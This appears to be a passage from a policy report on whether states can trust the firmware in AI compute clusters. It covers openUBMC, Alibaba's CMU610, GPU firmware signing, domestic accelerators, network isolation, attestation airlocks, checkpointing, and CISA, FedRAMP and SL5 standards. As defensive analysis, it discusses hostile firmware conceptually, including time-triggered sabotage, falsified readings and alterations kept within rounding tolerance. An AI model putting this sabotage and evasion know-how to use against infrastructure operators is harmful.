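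Much of that code is now public. Huawei announced openUBMC, an open-source BMC project separate from OpenBMC, in Shanghai on 19 September 2024, according to the server maker 神州鲲泰 (2024), one of its first partners. The community presented release 25.03 in May 2025. openUBMC's development committee first met in July 2025, with people from more than 30 companies, including internet firms, telecoms carriers, server vendors and makers of start-up firmware. By then, Henan Kunlun Technology had shown a commercial version on servers with Kunpeng processors and Ascend, Huawei's AI accelerator.

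New versions of openUBMC have come out about every three months. Its download page lists 26.09 as the latest version and 25.12 as a long-term version with 12 months of community support. BlueField's long-term versions receive up to three years of support.

Only part of the software on the chip is open source. The public repositories contain the programs for sensors, power, storage, network cards and user interfaces, along with a framework library for writing more of them. But according to openUBMC's own description, Kunpeng provides the BMC operating system and framework functions as a matching release with open interfaces. An open interface lets programmers call a component but doesn't give them its source code. The release notes for 26.06 also list five versions of a separate development kit, only two of which work with that release (openUBMC (2026)). An auditor would therefore have to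 ask Huawei for the source of the lowest layers, where an implant would be hardest to see.

The community's code is under Mulan PSL v2, a permissive Chinese licence that lets a manufacturer change the code and sell the result without publishing the changes. A buyer who read the community's version would still not see what a particular server maker had added.

openUBMC has had ordinary security problems too. Its June 2026 notes report that the integrity signature on community firmware had left out the bootloader, which made the signing chain incomplete. Release 26.06 corrected this. The same release fixed 22 catalogued vulnerabilities, all in general open-source components, and 15 of those were in Axios, a library for web requests that programmers use all over the world. A national BMC project that borrows such components gets their flaws as well.

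Release 26.06 also contained the shared administrator key that runZero reported in August 2026. The key is for SNMP, a protocol for monitoring equipment, and anyone who has it can reset the system or start a firmware upgrade. Moore rated the flaw as high severity. runZero's public notice does not list Huawei among the affected vendors, and neither Huawei nor the community appears to have responded publicly.

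The wider study did not find Chinese firmware noticeably better or worse than American firmware. Moore's team confirmed 12 findings each for Dell and H3C, a Chinese server maker, and nine each for Huawei and Supermicro. These counts depend on how much code the team could open and how long it looked, so they aren't a ranking of the companies, but they make it hard to argue that domestic origin produces safer code. Domestic firmware does give China control over repairs, since Huawei's engineers and signing keys are within the government's reach.

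China also lacks some of the institutions that would catch such mistakes. In *Trusted Security Applications Based on openUBMC*, 李 (2025), a Huawei hardware security specialist, writes that China has major gaps in code cross-auditing, secure signatures and the handover of trust between components. The article cites the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. reviews as a useful example, which is surprising because Huawei is central to China's effort to depend less on America.

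### Alibaba Cloud's small controller

Alibaba Cloud's servers have used OpenBMC on Aspeed's AST2600 in large numbers since 2022, eight years after the work began. As racks filled with cards that each needed a controller, the company designed a smaller and cheaper chip for them, the CMU610. Wang (2025), in *Zephyr-powered OpenBMC with LittleBMC SOC is developed by Alibaba Cloud*, reported in October 2025 that deployment was under way, three years after chip design began.

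A typical BMC needs separate chips for working memory, firmware storage, extra connections and the root of trust. The CMU610 combines all of these on one chip. Alibaba's research institute designed its two RISC-V cores, one to run security firmware and the other to run the management software. Alibaba Cloud's engineers give it 8 megabytes of main working memory and 32 megabytes of storage, which is too little for a normal OpenBMC system, so they replaced Linux with Zephyr, a much smaller operating system. They report keeping more than 90 percent of OpenBMC's code.

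Wang says the CMU610 cuts the system's cost by 80 percent, its power by 70 percent and its board area by 60 percent. These are the designer's own figures, without a published test, and they compare the chip with a larger controller that does more. Wang recommends the CMU610 for places where nobody needs a remote screen and keyboard, such as network cards, so it does not replace a server's main BMC. Most of the controllers in an AI rack may still be in such places.

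The change mainly gives Alibaba more reason to trust the chip, because it designed the cores, chose the code and can decide which keys the chip accepts. Outsiders have less to judge the chip by. After Wang proposed a joint working group to the OpenBMC community, Doman (2025), an Intel developer, asked in *It's time to build Zephyr Kernel WG in OpenBMC* how the new system starts its programs and whether there was any source code to look at. Another state that bought the CMU610 would be replacing a closed chip from a Taiwanese company with a closed chip from a Chinese one.

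### Europe, India and Russia

No other country has a programme on this scale. In Europe the nearest candidate is Bull, the former Atos business that designs its own supercomputer boards and has used OpenBMC on some servers. The French state agreed to buy it in 2025. Bull could probably give a European government access to BMC source code and a say in the signing keys. It also built JUPITER, Europe's first exascale computer, which opened in Germany in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Bull could choose JUPITER's boards, but it still needed Nvidia's closed firmware for the chips that do the calculations.

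India's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing designed a server called Rudra, which uses Intel host processors. In September 2024, the government opened three supercomputers based on it. Owning the board design would let India specify the BMC and its root of trust, which a buyer of finished servers can rarely do. The three supercomputers cost about 1.3 billion rupees (16 million dollars) in total, roughly the price of two Vera Rubin racks.

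A state that designs a BMC chip and has it made abroad keeps the design and the keys in a crisis, but may not get another delivery. The designers of Russia's Baikal and Elbrus processors lost their manufacturer in 2022, when the Taiwanese foundry TSMC stopped serving them after the invasion of Ukraine. The Russian server maker Yadro could continue with OpenBMC because it had its own copy of the software. It would be sensible for a state to order a lifetime's supply of its BMC chip at once, since controllers are cheap, although this would be impossible for accelerators.

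### Why GPU, adapter and DPU firmware resists replacement

The volunteers who develop Nouveau, a driver for Nvidia graphics cards, could write some of the firmware for the cards' small control processors, but only for cards sold until about 2014. They worked out the processors' instruction set by reverse engineering, and the hardware ran the programs they wrote.

Nvidia began to require signatures on important parts of this firmware with the second generation of its Maxwell chips. The volunteers had to wait for Nvidia to release signed images, and those images did not let them raise the chip's clock speed. Many cards therefore stayed at their slow start-up speed, so few people who needed performance would use the open driver.

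The large GSP firmware on later GPUs manages clock speeds. Linux 6.7, released in January 2024, let Nouveau load Nvidia's signed GSP image and use it to set those speeds. This made the cards much faster under the open driver but left the driver dependent on closed code. Nouveau's developers accepted this because the hardware would not run firmware they wrote themselves.

A leaked or donated key would not be enough on its own. Replacement firmware has to set up the memory, manage power within safe limits and run the links between GPUs, and the circuits that do this are mostly undocumented. Nvidia can also change all of these circuits in the next generation. A team that needed three years to reproduce one GPU's firmware would finish as the hardware was becoming obsolete.

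Network adapters pose the same difficulty, but one way around it is to use an open design on a programmable chip. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, published such a design, Corundum, in 2020. It reached 100 gigabits per second, a quarter of the speed of a ConnectX-7, so it would be better suited for storage or login machines than for traffic between GPUs. Amazon got much further with its own adapters, but it had a chip company to build them.

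A state can install its own Linux system on the main cores of a BlueField DPU and so replace the software that applies its network rules, but the adapter firmware and the root of trust underneath remain Nvidia's. If the state doesn't need the DPU's extra services, it can order nodes with plain adapters, which avoids having a second computer in the node.

### What a domestic accelerator gains and costs

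The only way to get rid of Nvidia's GPU firmware is to use another accelerator. Google did this with its TPUs, and Amazon's Annapurna team built Trainium after Nitro. In October 2025, ten years after buying Annapurna, Amazon opened a cluster with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. Few other companies could guarantee that many orders for their own chips.

China is the only state with a domestic alternative in large numbers. Huawei said in September 2025 that it planned to release its training chip, the Ascend 950DT, at the end of 2026. The table uses the manufacturers' figures. A petaflop is a million billion operations per second, measured here in FP8, a low-precision number format common in AI.

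| | Ascend 950DT | Blackwell GPU in a GB200 rack | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP8 petaflops | 1 | 5 | 17.5 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 144 | 186 | 288 |
| Memory speed, terabytes per second | 4 | 8 | 22 |

Matching the peak arithmetic of 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would take 500,000 of these Ascends. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei aimed to produce up to 1.6 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon inside the chips, in 2026. One such cluster could use about a third of those dies, or more if each chip needs two, as the earlier 910C does.

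Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 of its 910C chips, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that it outperforms a GB200 rack by about two thirds at 16-bit precision. The system needs nearly four times as much electricity as the rack, so each calculation takes a little over twice the energy. China has enough spare power for this, but a small state that has to build a power station for its cluster may not.

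Software for a replacement chip can be harder to develop than the chip itself. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. But in January 2026 another Chinese developer, Zhipu, released an image model that it had trained entirely on Ascend, though the model was far smaller than a frontier language model.

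In return, China gets an accelerator whose designers, source code and signing keys it can reach. It can send inspectors to Huawei and forbid an update, and the US government cannot order Huawei to sign anything. This gives China much better protection against sabotage by a foreign supplier, but none against accidental flaws. The hardware is also not entirely domestic. The analysis firm TechInsights took apart samples of the 910C in 2025 and found dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

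For any government other than China's, an Ascend chip is still an import, from China instead of the United States. Using Ascends could reduce the risk of an American order to stop a cluster, but would create the possibility of a Chinese one. The US Commerce Department also warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. A state that bought them to protect its supply of computing could lose access to Nvidia's next generation of chips.

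Truly domestic chips elsewhere are still made in small numbers. FuriosaAI, a South Korean company, received its first 4,000 mass-produced RNGD accelerators in January 2026. Each peaks at about half a petaflop in FP8, so the batch totals roughly two thousand petaflops, about as much as six GB200 racks. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes the chips, which are designed to run trained models and are not suited to training large ones. But South Korea could run a sensitive government service on them with firmware written and signed in the country.

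## Running a cluster on firmware that has not been verified

Most states will have to run at least part of a cluster on firmware that nobody outside the supplier has checked. They can still limit the harm it could do by restricting what each device can reach, and by preparing to carry on if some devices fail or misbehave. How well this works depends on the attack. Three cases cover most of the range:

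- An outsider has an exploit for the cluster's BMCs and is trying to get in.
- An implant is already in a node and needs instructions from outside.
- The firmware contains hostile code that acts alone, on a set date or during a certain workload.

The table gives a rough judgement of each control.

| Control | Outsider with a BMC exploit | Implant that needs instructions | Code that acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
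| No route outward from any network | Strong | Strong | No effect, except against theft |
| Dedicated BMC ports | Useful | Closes a second way out | No effect |
| IPMI and unused host links off | Removes many known flaws | Limits its spread | Little effect |
| Unique credentials | Limits a theft to one node | Limits its spread | No effect |
| IOMMU on | Limits what a captured device can read | The same | Partial |
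| Updates held back for testing | Harmful, as known flaws stay open | Some chance of a warning | Some chance of a warning |
| Outside measurement of power and traffic | May reveal the intruder | Reveals attempts to call out | Reveals stoppages and large slowdowns |
| Spare nodes from a second supplier | Keep some work going | Keep some work going | Keep some work going |
| Frequent checkpoints | Limit lost work | Limit lost work | Limit lost work |
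| Repeating some work on other hardware | May reveal tampering | May reveal tampering | The best check for wrong results |

### Closing the ways in and out

The most effective protection is a management network with no route to the outside. An outsider with a working exploit cannot deliver it, and an implant cannot receive instructions. The NSA implant that waited months before making contact could not have reached its operators from such a network. The data network also needs to have no outside route, because a hostile adapter or DPU could communicate over it without using the BMC's network.

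Cloudflare, which runs servers in more than 270 cities, is a good example of the practice. According to Chamorro and Weekly, its management networks are reachable only within their own data centres, and administrators must connect through a jump host, an intermediate machine that controls access. Cloudflare also logs every BMC's logins, restarts and firmware updates. When it learned of new BMC flaws, it found no sign of malicious activity. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because a compromised BMC could omit entries from its own log. Sending each entry to another machine immediately would at least preserve what the BMC recorded before an intruder took it over.

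Networks that are meant to be isolated often are not. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND on protecting AI developers from theft, cites one expert who said that isolated classified networks had about 300 unintended communications with the internet a year. It also cites the security company ESET, which identified 17 families of malware that had reached isolated networks on USB devices over 15 years, all with suspected links to states. Many classified networks run automatic tests for leaks, and a state could do the same in its cluster.

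Each BMC should have its own network port. If customers have to use the host's adapter, Dell advises them to separate the management traffic with a virtual network. This is weaker than a dedicated port because it relies on the adapter's closed firmware to keep the two kinds of traffic apart. Operators can also configure the switches to reject BMC addresses on ports meant for hosts. This would catch a BMC that someone had moved to the shared port, unless it imitated the host's address.

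Turning off IPMI and unused links between the host and the BMC closes many of the known ways into the BMC. Cloudflare keeps some host access to the BMC for updates and monitoring, but limits which programs on the host can use it. An intruder with administrator rights could probably remove a limit set only in the host's software, so it is better to enforce the limit in the BMC where the firmware supports this.

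Cloudflare renames and disables the factory accounts on its BMCs, changes their passwords, and regularly replaces the passwords of any fixed accounts. Unique passwords limit the damage from a stolen password to one node, but they don't help against flaws that bypass the login. runZero warns that the flaws it found in 2026 may let attackers get around the separation between networks, so an operator cannot rely on that separation alone.

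The IOMMU confines a compromised BMC or adapter to its assigned memory, but adapters in training clusters often bypass the IOMMU when they read GPU memory.

### Checking each node before it joins

Bolted, a research system for renting out whole servers, combines several of these precautions. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) describes how a server gets from the provider's pool to a customer.

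1. The server starts in the free state, with no connection to any customer's network.
2. Bolted moves it into an "airlock", an isolated network where the customer's own attestation service compares its firmware and software with a list of approved hashes.
3. If everything matches, the server joins the customer's network and receives keys for encrypting its storage and traffic. If not, Bolted rejects it and keeps it away from every customer.

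With Bolted, the provider has to control only the part that isolates servers from each other, which is just over 3,000 lines of code. A government team could read that in a few days. Where possible, Bolted also replaces the start-up firmware with a small open-source version that customers can rebuild and compare. If the manufacturer's firmware can't be replaced, the server runs it only long enough to load the open version.

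The servers keep no data on local disks and get everything they need over the network. An implant that wiped local disks, as iLOBleed did, would therefore destroy no data.

Preparing a server took about three minutes, and attestation added roughly 25 percent to that time. The slowdown in running programs varied much more. Programs that moved little data ran at almost full speed, some data-heavy programs ran about 30 percent slower, and for some applications the extra security added about 200 percent overhead. Training involves constant traffic between nodes, so a state should measure the slowdown on its own workload before deciding to encrypt everything.

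In 2019, GPUs and network cards had no standard way to prove which firmware they were running. Nvidia's current devices can prove this, so an airlock would be more useful today, but it would still admit a node whose approved firmware image contained a backdoor.

### Code that acts without instructions

Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, worked on machines with no internet connection. Their isolation made it harder to deliver, but once inside, it needed no further contact to find a particular arrangement of motor controllers, change the speed of the centrifuges, and replay normal readings to the operators. Researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had spread to other computers.

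Sabotaged firmware could disrupt an AI cluster without any signal from outside. An accidental bug in Nvidia's GPU microcode could hang the driver after 60 days of operation, and a saboteur could write the same fault on purpose.

The owner of an isolated cluster controls most of its clocks, and so can run a few test nodes with the date set months ahead to see whether anything fails. The owner can also restart nodes on different days, so that a hidden uptime counter would not reach its limit on all of them at once. Neither precaution helps if hidden code in the firmware is triggered by a workload that the test nodes can't reproduce, such as a job that uses 10,000 GPUs.

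Testing each update on a few nodes first, while other customers try it too, gives some protection. But a supplier's government could target one country's cluster by having the firmware check for certain serial numbers, and no other customer would notice.

Stuxnet's false readings also show why operators need instruments that do not depend on the nodes' firmware. The trays in a GB200 rack share one power bar, so a meter on the rack's supply cannot measure each tray separately, but it would show a drop of roughly 5 percent if one compute tray shut down. An independent network tap could reveal unexplained traffic. Neither instrument would detect a corrupted calculation, which takes about as much power as a correct one and may produce the same amount of traffic.

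### Second suppliers and saved work

Using two suppliers can reduce or increase risk, depending on how the operator combines their products. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for protecting AI developers against the most capable states, requires two encryption devices from different companies, in series, on each link between sites. An attacker has to defeat both to read the traffic.

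If a cluster uses nodes from two suppliers, an attacker can get in by defeating either supplier's firmware. Suppose each supplier independently has a 10 percent chance of shipping hostile code. The chance that at least one has done so is 19 percent, and the chance that both have is 1 percent. Adding a second supplier therefore makes a complete shutdown less likely but a leak more likely, unless the operator keeps the two groups' networks and data separate. The two suppliers' products also need different underlying firmware, because a flaw in shared firmware can affect several brands, as AMI's flaws did.

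Spare nodes can keep essential services running, but they cannot replace a whole cluster. Suppose every Nvidia node stopped with 30 days of training left, and the spares had a tenth of those nodes' capacity. Finishing the run would take 300 days. Engineers would also have to adapt the training program to the spares' non-Nvidia chips before the failure.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. The computer scientist John Young published a simple rule in 1974 for how often to make one. If saving takes time *δ* and failures occur on average every *M*, the interval that wastes the least time is about

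*τ* = √(2*δM*)

Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. If saving a checkpoint took a minute, the best interval between checkpoints would be about 19 minutes. Saving checkpoints and repeating lost work would then take about 10 percent of the time, not counting restarts. If sabotage doubled the number of interruptions, the operators could save every 14 minutes and lose about 15 percent of the time. An attacker who switched off random nodes would slow such a run, but would have to do so very often to stop it.

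Checkpoints help less if the attacker also damages them, or slowly corrupts the model before anyone notices. Operators should therefore keep some older copies offline, on equipment whose firmware comes from a different supplier.

To look for corruption, they can repeat a random 1 percent of training steps on the second supplier's machines. If hostile code altered *c* steps, and every altered step that they repeated gave a visibly different result, the chance of catching at least one would be

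1 − 0.99*ᶜ*

This reaches 95 percent at about 300 altered steps. The operators should choose which steps to repeat only after the steps have run, so that the code cannot avoid altering the ones that will be checked. Different chips round numbers differently, so the comparison has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a careful attacker could keep the alterations within that tolerance. Repeating steps on other Nvidia GPUs would allow a closer comparison and could expose one altered node. But if the same hostile firmware ran on all of them, the results might agree and still be wrong.

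### Official advice and patching deadlines

In June 2023 the NSA and CISA published joint advice on protecting BMCs. They recommended protecting BMC credentials, separating the network, installing updates and monitoring the firmware's integrity. The NSA's Neal Ziring said that effective defences for these controllers were "frequently overlooked" (NSA, 2023). SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers* describes the document as guidance, so following it was voluntary.

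CISA had issued *BOD 23-02* the day before. The order is legally binding, but only on civilian federal agencies. It covers server management interfaces such as iLO and iDRAC, along with routers and firewalls. An agency has 14 days to take an exposed interface off the internet or put a separate access-control system in front of it. A firewall or a virtual network is enough, so an agency could comply and still leave its BMCs open to an intruder on its internal network. The order also does not require agencies to examine BMC firmware.

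CISA's newer order, *BOD 26-04* (2026), sets deadlines for repairing flaws based on whether the device is publicly exposed, whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and whether it gives them total control. Agencies must meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026. The order does not apply to national security systems.

The MegaRAC flaw that attackers exploited in 2025 would be in the most urgent group. According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), an agency has three days to fix any known exploited flaw that gives total control, even on a device that is not publicly exposed, and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Taking a system off the internet can change the deadline for some less serious flaws, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, but it would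 not give an agency more time to fix the MegaRAC flaw.

The server's manufacturer may take more than three days to release a fix. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and points out that the guidance does not address flaws without a patch. A Verizon report cited by Tenable supports that doubt. It found that organisations had fully repaired only 26 percent of known exploited flaws in 2025, and that the median time for a full repair was 43 days.

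FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for the US government, is more flexible. Under FedRAMP (2026), a provider can first reduce the danger, for instance by making the flaw unreachable from the internet, and may then not need to repair it fully. The rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Amazon and Microsoft sell AI services under FedRAMP, so they will have to follow these rules. Certification will show that they handle known flaws promptly, but not that anyone has verified their BMC or GPU firmware.

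NIST's January 2025 draft overlay for high-performance computing adapts 60 of NIST's general security controls to supercomputers. It starts from the "moderate" set, which requires operators to detect unauthorised changes to firmware, but a hostile update signed by the supplier would count as authorised. No AI developer appears to have reported publicly that its training clusters follow the overlay or the 2023 advice on BMCs.

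### What isolation costs

Isolation slows down every update, because staff have to check it and carry it into the cluster on a disk, which could itself bring in malware. Dell recommends installing every new BMC image, even when the release notes mention no security fix. A state that tests each release for a month accepts a month of exposure to known flaws in return for some protection against a hostile update. That is reasonable if the flaw is in a service the state has switched off, but much riskier if software on the host can exploit the flaw.

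The state also loses remote help from its suppliers. An Nvidia engineer who could normally inspect a faulty rack remotely within the hour might have to wait while local staff remove secrets from the logs and carry the logs out of the facility. Thiergart and colleagues would let suppliers' engineers enter the most secure areas only with a continuous escort. A cluster with no outbound network connection also could not comply with a law that required GPUs to report their location.

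RAND describes a tactic in which an attacker disrupts an important service, expecting that the organisation, rushing to repair it, will connect debugging equipment to its isolated network. Operators should decide in advance who may connect which equipment during an emergency, and practise recovering without the supplier's help.

### Security levels for AI developers

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels for AI developers by the attackers each should withstand, from amateurs at Security Level 1 (SL1) to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at Security Level 5 (SL5). The lowest levels have few firmware requirements. For SL1, the report calls for modern devices with a root of trust, and for SL2, it suggests installing security updates on production systems within 21 days.

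The draft by Thiergart and colleagues, published in March 2026, is a first attempt to turn SL5 into detailed requirements. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. Under the draft, the developer's network has no outside connections, and the most valuable models sit in an inner network with a hardware limit on outgoing data. At one megabit per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about three months. The limit protects small secrets much less well, because a stolen encryption key could still get through in a fraction of a second.

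The draft requires AI accelerators to reject any firmware the manufacturer has not signed, prove what they have loaded, and block the host from sensitive memory without relying on the host's software. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell does not meet the memory isolation requirement because it depends on a protected environment in the host's processor. Buyers would also test a sample of accelerators before accepting them and inspect critical hardware with methods such as X-rays. The draft refers to existing government standards for start-up checks on other components, which would include BMCs.

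These rules suit a developer that trusts its chip supplier. A state worried about the supplier itself would still face its main risk, because a requirement for manufacturer-signed firmware keeps out thieves but not the supplier. The draft does ask for several suppliers where the market allows, and for custom-built replacements where the supply-chain risk is unacceptable.

No AI developer appears to have reported reaching SL5. The task force behind the draft wants to make that possible by 2028 or 2029 and lists the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI are among the contributors, but that does not commit their companies to the standard. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not be enough. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a related study on protecting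 research ideas, warns that some measures at the top levels might need government support and years of preparation.

A government already has some things private developers lack, including secure buildings and the legal power to vet staff, but it may have less influence over the chips. Thiergart and colleagues advise buyers to negotiate security features while a chip is still being designed, and a state that orders a few thousand nodes will rarely be involved that early.
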